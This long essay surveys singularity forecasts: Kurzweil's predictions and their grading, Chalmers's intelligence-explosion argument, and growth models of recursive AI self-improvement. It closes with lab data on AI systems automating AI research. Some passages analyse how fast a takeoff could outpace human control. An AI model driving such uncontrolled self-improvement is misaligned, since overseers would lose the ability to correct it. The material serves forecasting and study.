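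Kurzweil addresses the general objection in a passage from his 2005 book, reprinted in *Responses to contrarianism in AI*. He calls it the "criticism from Malthus", after the economist who thought population would outgrow the food supply. He answers that each paradigm reaches a limit but the series of paradigms continues, because the resources needed to store or process one bit of information are tiny. He accepts that physics eventually limits the whole series. In 2001 he wrote that computing would not approach those limits this century, and in 2010 that it would reach them late in the century, but both forecasts put the limits after 2045, his date for the Singularity.

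Computing has gained more than a hundredfold since Modis's 2006 article, so if its growth curve was already bending then, a multiple of ten was far too low. But a lengthening doubling time is the kind of bend he was looking for. The disagreement is over whether the next paradigm will arrive before the slowdown becomes serious. Past transitions between paradigms are some evidence that it will, though five paradigms are a small sample.

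Myers attacked a different part of the argument. Kurzweil had reasoned that the human genome compresses to about 50 million bytes, that about half of that describes the brain, and that the brain's design is therefore equivalent to a million lines of code. In Gizmodo's *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, Myers responded that the design isn't in the genome. The genome contains molecular tools and rules for using them, and the brain takes shape as cells interact in ways biologists barely understand.

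Kurzweil replied that he expected people to understand the brain's basic principles within two decades, not one, as Myers had reported. In *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, Myers (2010) said that he had never objected to the timescale and that Kurzweil had no grounds for giving any date. A better answer to Myers is that Kurzweil had already described the brain in 2006 as a pattern that expands from a much simpler design, so he wasn't claiming that the genome lists every connection. Even so, short instructions can be extremely hard to understand. The size of the genome limits how much information an embryo inherits, but it is little help in estimating how long scientists will need to work out what the embryo does with that information.

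Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, argued in 2011 that the software needed for the singularity would not be ready by 2045. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* lists the three ways he considered to get it: understand the brain in detail, duplicate a brain, or build something equivalent from scratch. Allen thought understanding the brain gets harder as research progresses, because each level of explanation reveals a more complicated one beneath. Duplicating a brain would take much the same knowledge, since even a perfect scan is useless unless we know how the parts behave. He also saw no sign that AI research was improving exponentially.

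Kurzweil agreed that hardware was not enough, and had called it "a necessary but not sufficient condition" ten years earlier. On software, he replied that brain scanning and simulation were also improving exponentially, and that the brain itself showed that the methods of intelligence exist and that people can find them. AI Impacts judged that Allen had not supported his claims about speed well enough to settle the matter. Since then, researchers have made great progress by building AI from scratch, without first understanding the brain, and AI now proves major mathematical theorems. Allen was too pessimistic about AI, but his doubts about brain science, on which the merger depends, have held up much better.

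The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected more to Kurzweil's outlook than to his calculations. In a comment reproduced in *Hofstadter on AI*, he was glad that AI still had a very long way to go, and said that the supposedly optimistic visions of Kurzweil and others struck him as "a deeply pessimistic view of the nature of the human mind". Kurzweil does not think he is belittling the mind, because he holds that a machine with human-level intelligence would have to match its subtlety, including its creativity and its response to emotion. By 2023 Hofstadter no longer thought AI had so far to go. He had come to something like Kurzweil's view of the pace, but took no pleasure in it. *Douglas Hoftstadter concerned about AI xrisk* quotes him saying that the accelerating progress had caught him off guard, and comparing the feeling to terror at an oncoming tsunami.

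### How often Kurzweil has been right

Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* contains long lists of predictions for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. In 2010 he graded the first list himself. Of 147 predictions, he rated 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partly correct and 3 wrong, and he combined the first two groups to get 86%. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* gives an earlier count in which he divided the same book into 108 predictions and rated 89 entirely correct and 13 essentially correct, a total of 94%.

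Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who studied AI forecasts, thought somebody else should grade Kurzweil's predictions for 2009. In Armstrong (2013), *Assessing Kurzweil*, he reports splitting them into 172 statements and recruiting volunteers online. Nine volunteers worked through the statements in random order and made 531 judgments on a five-point scale from true to false. Armstrong, who published his instructions in a companion post, told them to allow Kurzweil two extra years, until 2011, not to mark him down for obvious predictions, and not to give vague statements the benefit of the doubt. A second group, recruited through the volunteering site Youtopia, graded the predictions considerably more harshly.

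Armstrong repeated the exercise with the predictions for 2019. This involved 105 statements and 34 volunteers, who made 3,078 judgments. About half of the judgments were "false", the worst rating available.

| Assessor | Year predicted | Statements | True or nearly | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% |
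| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 171 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 2019 | 105 | about 24% | about 65% |

Some of the disagreement about Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 is over what the words mean. He predicted that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", and marked this correct because people carried music players in their pockets and wore small ones as pins. He also predicted telephones that translate speech. None were on sale in mid-2009, but several translation apps appeared by the end of the year. He counts predictions that came true within a few years as essentially correct, because the book made them for decades rather than single years. That is reasonable for the translating telephone, but it is harder to defend a marking system in which only three of 147 predictions count as wrong.

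Kurzweil's score also depends on how the scorer divides up the text. He wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of Armstrong's volunteers marked the first half false and the second half true, so Kurzweil got half credit for predicting that most local roads would not change. A scorer who requires every part of a prediction to come true will give a much lower score. In *Futurist predictions*, the programmer Dan Luu puts Kurzweil's accuracy at 7%.

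Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster and a very poor judge of his own accuracy. He pointed out that even 30% is far better than chance for predictions this specific. But many of the predictions depend on one another. If computers get much smaller and cheaper, a dozen predictions about small, cheap computers come true together, so one good idea can be counted as twelve successes.

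### Machines, bodies and brains

The percentages don't show that Kurzweil's accuracy varied by subject. His best predictions were about what software would do. He wrote in the 1980s that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, and Deep Blue did so in 1997. In 1999 he forecast widespread neural networks and everyday speech recognition and translation, all of which arrived, though some came years late. In his 2001 essay he imagined training large neural networks to understand language and then having them read all the world's literature. That is a fair description of how today's language models began, and few people expected it at the time. But he thought copying the brain's design was the more promising way to get the software.

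Kurzweil did much worse with virtual reality. Armstrong's volunteers were unanimous on only five of the statements about 2019. They marked all five false, and most of the five described convincing simulated companionship or touch.

Kurzweil's predictions about human health have failed badly. *Kurzweil's Bad Predictions About 2019* (2019) compares his forecast that life expectancy would exceed 100 by that year with the actual US figure of 78.9. In 2010 he argued that medicine would improve exponentially because it had become an information technology, now that scientists could read genes and design treatments on computers. Drug discovery had previously depended on lucky accidents, he wrote, so it had improved only linearly. He put life expectancy in 2010 at close to 80, and by 2019 it was no higher in the United States.

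Faster computers make it easier to read a genome or propose a drug, but researchers still have to give the drug to people and wait, sometimes for years, to see whether they live longer. Kurzweil's distinction also makes his law hard to disprove, because he could say that any field that fails to accelerate has not yet become an information technology. When critics asked why razors with ever more blades don't follow the law, he replied that shavers are "not (yet) an information technology".

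His best-known medical forecast is "longevity escape velocity", the point at which medicine adds at least a year to people's remaining life expectancy for every year that passes. He expects the most careful people to reach it in the early 2030s. By his figures, average life expectancy rose from 37 to nearly 80 in two hundred years, or about one year every five years. Much of that gain came from preventing child deaths, which doesn't extend the remaining life of a sixty-year-old. To reach escape velocity, adults' remaining life expectancy would have to rise at least five times as fast within a decade. A drug that slowed ageing could quickly speed up the gains, but the record so far shows no such change.

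The nanobot predictions are due sooner. Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that robots the size of blood cells would be viable by 2030 and that billions of them could travel through the brain's capillaries, scanning every important detail. They are also supposed to connect people's brains to the cloud by the 2030s. The devices that surgeons implant in brains today are electrodes, which fall far short of this. Missing the 2030 date would not prove that nanobots are impossible, but it would delay the merger of humans and machines even if machines reached human level on time. Growth in computing power would not make up for that delay.

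Kurzweil's predictions of the gain in intelligence have also varied. In 2001 he wrote that nonbiological intelligence would be trillions of trillions of times more powerful than human intelligence by the end of the century. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him saying that people will multiply their effective intelligence "a billion fold" by 2045 through merging with machines, but in his 2024 book he predicted a millionfold gain by the same year. Some of these figures describe a whole civilisation and others a single person, so they do not all conflict. However, the last two both describe what people gain from the merger, and they differ by a factor of a thousand.

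Kurzweil told ACM Ubiquity (2006) that information technology doubles in power every year and would grow by a factor of a billion in 25 years. But doubling every year for 25 years gives a factor of about 34 million. A billion would need a doubling every ten months on average, which again assumes double exponential growth, and computing has not kept to that pattern.

### The 2029 date

In 2002 Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor made a $20,000 bet on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. Kurzweil bet that one would. In the test, judges chat by text with a machine and with people and try to tell which is which. Language models have already fooled people in five-minute conversations, but the bet has stricter rules. Each of three judges spends two hours with the computer and two hours with each of three people. The computer has to convince at least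 two judges that it is human, and it has to rank at least as high as two of the three people when the judges rate how human each one seems.

Passing the test would not show that a machine can do all the intellectual work that people can. A model could also fail for reasons largely unrelated to intelligence, such as knowing too much or answering too fast. Kurzweil's forecast for 2029 is more demanding than his bet, since he has repeatedly said that by then an AI will be able to "do everything that any human being can do".

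Kurzweil's date, which was bold in 1999, now looks ordinary. In May 2026 Hassabis expected AGI within four years. By October he expected it within two to three years, in 2028 or 2029, and said that his estimate kept getting nearer. In November his DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at more than half, and provisionally at 65%, which leaves roughly a one-in-three chance that even this will take longer.

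The three men mean slightly different things. Legg's minimal version is a low bar. Hassabis requires the full range of human cognitive abilities, and has proposed training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and testing whether it can derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Almost no human could pass that test. Kurzweil's wording, taken literally, covers Einstein, but also plumbers and surgeons, whose work requires hands as well as intelligence. A machine could therefore meet Legg's standard in 2027, and Kurzweil's prediction for 2029 could still fail.

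## The argument for an intelligence explosion

The argument for an intelligence explosion starts from the point that a machine that met Kurzweil's standard for 2029 could do everything a person can do, including AI research. Good pointed out that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines.

Chalmers argues that if people design a machine more intelligent than themselves, it can design a better machine than any that people could design. Since people could design the first machine, the second must be better than the first. The same reasoning applies to the second machine and every one after it, which gives an endless series of improvements. But the argument doesn't establish how large the improvements are, and if they keep shrinking, they may not add up to much.

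Chalmers turns the reasoning into an argument with three premises:

1. There will be AI before long, meaning machines at least as intelligent as an average person.
2. If there is AI, there will soon be AI+, which is more intelligent than the ablest human.
3. If there is AI+, there will soon be AI++, his term for superintelligence.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon" means within decades, so the argument could succeed even if Kurzweil's timetable fails completely. The economist Robin Hanson objected that such a slow conclusion was hardly new, since IQ scores and human culture were improving anyway. In his 2012 reply to critics, Chalmers answered that IQ scores rise by about three points a decade, or 90 points in 300 years, which might amount to AI+ but would fall far short of AI++.

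Each premise also carries the qualification "absent defeaters". Chalmers's published definition of a defeater covers anything that stops intelligent systems from using an ability they have to create other intelligent systems, such as a war, a shortage of resources, a ban or a lack of interest. Pigliucci complained in his IEET article that the qualification makes the argument empty, because it amounts to saying that something is true unless something proves it false. But the definition is narrower than that. If nobody could build a machine more intelligent than people, the argument would be wrong, because that inability would not count as a defeater.

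Chalmers thinks the most likely defeater is that people or the machines won't want to continue creating more intelligent machines. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the computer scientist Hutter (2012) agrees that this is the most likely defeater, but doesn't consider it very likely. When Chalmers raised the subject at the West Point military academy, the cadets and staff doubted that the US government would try to prevent AI+, because a foreign power might then build it first.

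### Reaching and passing the human level

Chalmers's main argument for the first premise is that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely, and that the simulation would behave intelligently. Philosophers such as John Searle have argued that a simulated brain might have no mind. Chalmers avoids that dispute by defining intelligence in terms of behaviour, since a machine that acted like a superintelligence would transform the world whether or not it was conscious.

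Chalmers also argued that if evolution could produce intelligence without foresight, engineers should be able to do it faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out a weakness in this argument. Intelligence may evolve on almost no planets, and anyone able to consider the question would still live on one where it did. Chalmers later gave the argument a secondary role.

Researchers got this far through machine learning, which Chalmers had listed as another possible route. Pigliucci wrote that AI had little to show for decades of work, probably because human intelligence is not algorithmic in the way computer programs are. The first premise is much easier to accept now that computer programs prove major theorems.

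Chalmers bases the second premise on the idea of an extendible method, which people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Human reproduction produces human-level intelligence, but it isn't extendible, because getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. Brain simulation has a similar limit, because making a simulation more accurate doesn't make it more intelligent than the original brain. Machine learning is extendible, since engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer.

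An opponent could still say that human intelligence is at or near the maximum. Chalmers replies that it would be surprising if evolution had recently reached the upper limit. The logician Selmer Bringsjord objected that a computer of one mathematical class cannot create one of a higher class. But Chalmers points out that mice, apes and Einstein may all belong to the same class, so machines could be much more intelligent than humans without belonging to a higher one.

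People might also pass the present human level themselves. Chalmers lists genes, drugs, surgery, education and implants as possible means, and thinks an enhanced person might discover further enhancements. However, he suspects that enhancement that keeps a biological core would be at best the first stage of an explosion, because biological processing is slow and the brain's architecture limits what it can do. Hutter expects the artificial part of an augmented brain to grow until it makes the biological part superfluous. If they are right, Kurzweil's merger would be a short stage on the way to people becoming machines.

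### The proportionality thesis

The third premise depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, the claim that more intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine is 10% more intelligent than its designer, then after 49 rounds the latest machine is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the first designer. If the gains instead shrink by half each round, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, even an infinite number of rounds would raise intelligence by only about 21% in total.

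The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever-smaller increases reaches a limit. Chalmers answered that his argument stipulates a minimum increase in every round. This answers the formal objection, but critics can still ask why anyone should assume that minimum. Chalmers accepts that the thesis is the key issue, and was disappointed that none of the 26 articles responding to his paper focused on it.

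His evidence for the thesis is weak. He observes that Alan Turing's advantage in design ability over an average person was relatively small, yet Turing could design a computer and an average person could design nothing important. But Turing built on centuries of mathematics, and we can infer little from one great invention about whether the next improvement will be harder to find than the last.

A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences applied Good's reasoning to education. If people could train a "superteacher" better than any existing teacher, the superteacher could train still better teachers, leading to a teaching explosion. Hardly anyone expects this, probably because pupils' brains limit what even the best teaching can achieve. AI design may be different, since designers can change the system itself as well as its training. But the parody shows that Good's reasoning also needs evidence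 that successive improvements in a given field do not shrink.

### Whether intelligence has a scale

Describing a system as 10% more intelligent assumes that intelligence is a single quantity. Pigliucci thought intelligence was notoriously hard to define and even harder to measure, and complained that Chalmers's talk replaced it with an unspecified quantity "G". In the published paper, G is any ability for which an increase brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems that have G. H is some other ability that people care about, and a large enough increase in G must always increase H. For example, G could be programming ability and H a particular kind of reasoning.

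This version no longer needs a general measure of intelligence, but its conclusion is narrower, since only abilities linked to G would explode. Chalmers suggests that scientific ability is more likely to be linked to G than happiness is.

Hutter shows how the choice of scale can make steady progress look like an explosion. Chess has a perfect strategy, although no computer could work it out in full. If perfect play scores 1, a program might improve steadily over a year, scoring 0.5 halfway through, 0.9 after nine-tenths of the year and 1 at the end. On a different scale, 1/(1 − score), the same program's results would be 2, 10 and infinity. Hutter considers the original scale more natural, since a program that scores 1 is not infinitely better than one that scores 0.999.

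Hutter and a colleague have also defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. On their scale, which runs from zero to one, a theoretical agent that no real computer could run has the highest possible score. Intelligence therefore has an upper limit by this definition, but nobody knows how far below it people are. Hutter doubts that they are close to it but cannot rule it out.

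### The explosion in speed

The simplest version of the argument is about speed, which is easier to measure than intelligence. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff published it in 1985, and Yudkowsky condensed it in 1996. Suppose engineers need two years to double the speed of computers, and AIs that think at human speed take over from them. The AIs also need two years for the first doubling. They then think twice as fast, so they do the next two years of work in one. The following doublings take six months, three months and so on. In years, 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four.

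After ten doublings, the machines are about a thousand times as fast and the singularity is a day and a half away. After twenty, they are a million times as fast and it is two minutes away. Yudkowsky predicted a singularity by 2021, and he later marked the page "obsolete".

The example assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of thought, but chipmakers have needed more and more researchers to keep Moore's law going. It also assumes that thinking is the only work required, when chip factories also take time to build.

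Whether faster machines would be more intelligent is also disputed. Hutter imagines a simulated world in which the inhabitants and their surroundings speed up together. The inhabitants would notice the change only if they looked out at the real world, which would seem to slow down. He adds that people are more intelligent than dogs, not faster. Chalmers replies that enough speed would have much the same effect as intelligence. He imagines a being that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years, and compares the gap between it and people to the gap between people and dogs.

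### The growth equation

Many researchers describe the feedback with the equation dA/dt = kA^r. Here A is a measure of AI's capability, dA/dt is the rate at which it improves, and k is a constant. The exponent r measures how strongly capability feeds back into further improvement. If A doubles, the rate of improvement doubles when r = 1, quadruples when r = 2 and rises by about 41% when r = ½.

Suppose A starts at 1 and k is ½ per year. For r = 1, A grows exponentially, with A = e^(t/2). For r = 2, dividing by A² and integrating gives 1 − 1/A = t/2, so A = 2/(2 − t). This is the hyperbolic curve, whose doubling time halves with each doubling.

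| Years | r = ½ | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 1.89 | 2.12 | 4 |
| 1.9 | 2.18 | 2.59 | 20 |
| 1.99 | 2.24 | 2.70 | 200 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 2.72 | no finite value |
| 10 | 12.25 | 148 | – |

For any r above 1, A reaches infinity at a finite date. With these starting values, that date is 2/(r − 1) years away, which is 20 years for r = 1.1 and 200 years for r = 1.01. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) gives the general formula as the latest possible date for anything that grows at least this fast. But growth with r = 1.01 looks almost the same as growth with r = 1 for a long time. After ten years, A is 169 with r = 1.01 and 148 with r = 1, a difference too small to detect with rough measurements.

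In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to two thousand years of world population data. The curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, as Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) note in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*. By the time that date passed, population growth had been slowing since the late 1960s.

### Diminishing returns to research

The value of r depends on how much each additional researcher achieves and how quickly researchers use up the easy ideas. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord sets out the standard derivation in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026), starting from the economist Charles Jones's 1995 model of research, dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β), where L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity.

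Lambda (λ) measures how much extra researchers add. Doubling their number doubles the pace of research if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41% if λ is ½ because they duplicate one another's work. Beta (β) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 1 and the number of researchers stays the same, the percentage growth rate halves every time A doubles. Any β above zero makes growth slower than exponential unless the number of researchers increases. In Jones's account, technology grew exponentially because the population did.

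AI could supply those researchers. Let A be the efficiency of AI software and C the available computing power, so the amount of AI labour is L = C·A. Better software then allows more artificial researchers to work on the same computers. Putting C·A in place of L gives

dA/dt = δ·C^λ·A^λ·A^(1−β) = δ·C^λ·A^(1+λ−β).

If C stays fixed, this is the growth equation with r = 1 + λ − β. Growth reaches infinity in finite time if λ is greater than β, meaning that the extra researchers more than make up for ideas getting harder to find. For example, λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5 give r = 1.2, but if β is 1 instead, r is only 0.7.

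Other authors use r for the ratio λ/β. The threshold is still 1, but the first of those examples gives 1.4 instead of 1.2. Li and colleagues use the ratio, with central estimates of λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 from a September 2026 working paper by Alan Chan and colleagues. With these estimates, either definition gives about 1.39 because β is so close to 1.

A λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high. It means that doubling the number of researchers would multiply the pace of research by 2.6, whereas Jones assumed that duplicated effort keeps λ at 1 or below. With λ at 1 and the same β, r would be 0.99 by either definition, just too low for an explosion. Chan and colleagues cite one estimate of the ratio with a 90% range from 0.73 to 2.09, so the true value could be above or below the threshold.

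Ord points out that A in this model measures efficiency, so the amount of AI labour explodes, not its intelligence. He regards the model as something of a lower bound, since the machines could also work on becoming more intelligent.

Research needs computing power as well as labour. AI researchers run experiments, and a larger workforce would have to share the same computers. Hutter thought an explosion on a fixed amount of computing power was implausible even with better algorithms. He is right that fixed hardware must set a limit, but the limit could be far above the human level. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* accepts that such bottlenecks would slow progress, but argues that they could be overcome because better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient. That helps only if the computing power needed for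 the next improvement's experiments doesn't grow just as fast.

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model more than software. In their model, different fields of research speed one another up, and higher economic output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these effects together outweigh diminishing returns. When they simulated full automation of software research with 5% automation elsewhere, the model reached a singularity within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't change this result if automation of the remaining tasks advances fast enough. That is a demanding condition, because the tasks that resist automation longest are the most likely bottlenecks.

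Power and hardware also set limits. Jafari and colleagues show how to derive ceilings on the rate of improvement from a data centre's power supply, cooling and memory bandwidth. Such ceilings can rule out infinite capability, but an explosion that stopped at a thousand times today's capability would still be one in Good's sense.

### Ord's results and generation time

Ord first considers a rate of improvement, f(A), that is not a simple power of A. The time needed for each small gain is the size of the gain divided by f(A), so the time needed to reach infinity is the integral of 1/f(A) from the starting level upwards. A reaches infinity at a finite date if f(A) stays positive and this integral is finite. Ord calls the second requirement the blow-up condition. The integral is finite for f(A) = A² and infinite for f(A) = A, which matches the two solutions above.

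Growth can be faster than any exponential and still be finite at every date. If f(A) = A log A and A starts at 2, it passes 6 after one unit of time, 160 after two, a million after three and 27,000 trillion after four. This could happen if A were the number of AI researchers and each one's productivity rose with the logarithm of their number. Kurzweil preferred this equation in a 2003 exchange with Vinge and Moravec because it avoids infinity and gives the double exponential growth that he saw in the history of computing.

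Growth this fast without a singularity is impossible with an ordinary power of A, and even the more general equation produces it only in a narrow range of cases. It becomes the normal case once Ord accounts for generation time, the time it takes for one round of AI building better AI. The growth equation assumes that every improvement immediately helps to produce the next, but a new model has to finish training before it can help to design its successor. Ord compares this to feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second for each trip, so the volume rises in steps.

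If every round takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date. Each round makes a finite improvement, so A cannot reach infinity by that date, however large the improvements are. Ord proves that a singularity in this model requires both that the generation times shrink so fast that their total is finite and that A eventually passes every limit.

He gives two examples. In the first, the rounds take 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ of a year and so on, and each round multiplies A by 2^A. The total time grows without limit, so there is no singularity. In the second, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. The total time is finite, and A reaches infinity within it.

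The examples also show that a mathematical singularity may matter little in practice. If A starts at 1 in the first example, it passes 2,000 within two years, and one round later it has more than 600 digits. In the second, which is the only one with a singularity, A becomes infinite after about a hundred years but grows very slowly until near the end. The first is therefore far more worrying for anyone concerned that machines will improve too fast for humans to control.

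Yudkowsky's four-year example changes in the same way if each doubling also needs three months in a factory. The doublings then take 2¼ years, 1¼ years, 9 months, 6 months and so on, but never less than three months. After four years, when the original example reaches infinity, these machines are only four times as fast as at the start. After ten years, however, they have doubled in speed 24 times and are almost 17 million times as fast.

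Ord expects something similar in reality. Some improvements take only seconds, such as changes to the software that directs an AI model, but he thinks these would soon run out if nothing else improved. Better training methods take months, and new chipmaking technology takes decades. He finds it plausible that automation would first shorten the rounds of improvement, making growth faster than exponential. Once the rounds could get no shorter, growth would settle into a much steeper exponential and eventually level off.

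He also stresses that AI progress could be dangerously fast without any of this. If automation simply made research ten times as fast, a decade of progress would take a year.

### What measurements can show

Measuring r over the past two years could not confirm or rule out an explosion, because the blow-up condition depends on f(A) at every future level of A, and returns could later rise or fall. Ord would still regard a value above 1 as some evidence for an explosion. A recent trend in generation times would be inconclusive too, since they might shrink quickly for several rounds and then stop shrinking.

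Rising growth rates do not prove that growth is hyperbolic either. If capability, A, grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the pattern continued, A would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, and never reach infinity.

Whether progress looks explosive also depends on the scale used to measure it. Researchers usually rate chess programs on the Elo scale, where their progress has been roughly linear. Elo is a logarithm of the odds of winning, so the same progress is exponential when measured by the odds. Taking a logarithm can hide growth faster than exponential, but it cannot hide a singularity, because the logarithm of a quantity that goes to infinity also goes to infinity. Other changes of scale can create a singularity. For example, if an AI system's reliability rises to 100%, the average time between its mistakes becomes infinite, even though it may be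 no better at harder tasks.

Ord therefore suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training. This could not settle the matter, but it would be useful because a minimum generation time is one of the clearest obstacles to a singularity.

### A range of dates

The growth equation gives one exact date for the singularity. In October 2026, Li and colleagues replaced that date with a probability distribution. In their model, improvements arrive at random times, but on average more often as capability grows. The threshold stays the same, so an explosion is certain if r, the ratio λ/β, is above 1 and impossible otherwise. The date depends on chance and on whether progress comes in many small improvements or a few large ones.

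For example, with Chan and colleagues' central estimates and a doubling time that starts at about four and a half months, the equation without randomness puts the singularity 16.65 months away.

| Effect of each improvement on capability | Average wait in months | 90% range in months | Chance within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 1% | 16.7 | 15.5–17.9 | almost zero |
| Adds 10% | 17.0 | 13.4–21.0 | 0.7% |
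| Doubles it | 19.0 | 9.7–31.9 | 14% |
| Multiplies it by ten | 25.2 | 6.9–57.0 | 20% |

As the date approaches, the uncertainty in a forecast shrinks only in proportion to the remaining wait. If each improvement doubles capability, the average wait is always about 4.2 times the current expected doubling time. Someone who needs a year to prepare and wants a 95% chance of being ready has to start while the expected doubling time is at least 5.6 months.

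Li and colleagues also calculated how soon an ideal observer could tell accelerating progress from steady exponential growth with a 5% chance of error. The observer sees every improvement and knows exactly how much acceleration to look for. If each improvement adds 1%, the observer needs 130 of them, which takes 6.6 months on average and leaves about ten months. If each one doubles capability, the observer needs only nine, but they take 17.3 months and leave less than two months. Real observers know far less, so they would probably take longer.

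These calculations assume that each improvement immediately helps produce the next. Li and colleagues agree with Ord that any fixed delay, however short, removes the singularity. With a three-month delay and the same estimates, the logarithm of capability still eventually doubles about every 6.4 months, far faster than exponential growth.

Uncertainty about r matters more than luck. Li and colleagues fitted a distribution to the range from 0.73 to 2.09 and got a 74% chance that r is above 1. If it is, the median wait for an explosion is 17.3 months, but there is a 15% chance that the wait is longer than five years. The average wait is infinite because an explosion takes so long when r is barely above 1. Li and colleagues rightly call these figures illustrations, not forecasts, since the model keeps r constant forever and leaves out shortages of computing power and data.

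## Evidence from AI laboratories and the economy

AI models already do much of the work that an intelligence explosion would require. Clark told his IMF audience that the models write software better and more efficiently than the vast majority of software engineers. He said people had also used them to propose solutions to long-standing mathematical problems such as the Jacobian conjecture, and that in many cases the models had supplied the core insights. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's Clark Urges Governments to Prepare for AI-Driven Science* (2026) mentions a physics paper in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of 50 problems.

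Besides solving problems that others have clearly defined, AI researchers have to decide which experiments to run with scarce computing power and whether a surprising result means anything. The best evidence on whether AI can do this work comes from the companies that build it, and they also decide how much of that evidence to publish.

### What Anthropic has measured

The most detailed public figures are in *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, or accepted into its main body of software, up from the low single digits before the company launched its coding agent in February 2025. The 80% figure counts lines that Anthropic can trace to Claude, and it is probably too low, because some of the remaining lines came from other automatic tools. The typical engineer was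 also merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

Anthropic gives every new model the same optimisation test. The model receives code that trains a small AI system and has to make the code run as fast as possible without changing what it does. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average, and in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The starting code left a lot of room for improvement, so the result does not imply a 52-fold speedup in training real models. But every model took the same test, so their results can be compared.

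According to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, the length of the tasks that models can complete has been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months previously. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. That length was about four minutes for the best Claude model in March 2024, 90 minutes a year later, and twelve hours a year after that. However, Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the twelve-hour model could manage only one-hour tasks if it had to succeed 80% of the time.

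Doubling every four months means growing eightfold in a year. *METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth at about tenfold a year but forecasts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, because companies have been moving computing power into reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of their spending, it can't keep growing faster than the total. A commenter on Todd's essay objected that a junior programmer who gets good at tasks lasting several weeks does not automatically become able to plan a project lasting several years.

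Anthropic's evidence on research judgment is more mixed. In April 2026 it asked a team of Claude agents to work on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Success meant closing the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

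Anthropic also picked 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025. But at 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. At those rates, a model would beat the researcher more than half the time only if researchers took wrong turns at more than two-thirds of such moments.

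The share of work that Claude does with little guidance has since risen quickly. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*, reports that Claude was "leading" 26% of the company's model research and development in August, up from none in February. Anthropic defines leading as completing most of a task from a high-level request, under human supervision. By August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic. Claude was not necessarily responsible for a quarter of the progress, because the 26% is a share of the work and the rest probably includes the hardest decisions.

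### From more code to faster progress

Anthropic says the eightfold growth in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, worked out how much it might mean for research. In Kwa's example, a researcher spends half her time writing code and half on other work, such as thinking and talking to colleagues. If every experiment needed fixed amounts of both, even instant coding would only double her output, and she would have no use for more than twice as much code. An eightfold increase therefore suggests either that much of the new code is of little use or that extra code can partly replace other work.

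Kwa assumes that code can replace other work to some extent, using a standard economic formula in which research output is the square root of the code multiplied by the square root of everything else. Eight times as much code therefore gives √8, or about 2.8, times the output per researcher. Kwa also tried several other assumptions about how easily code replaces other work, and most gave results between 2.7 and 3.1.

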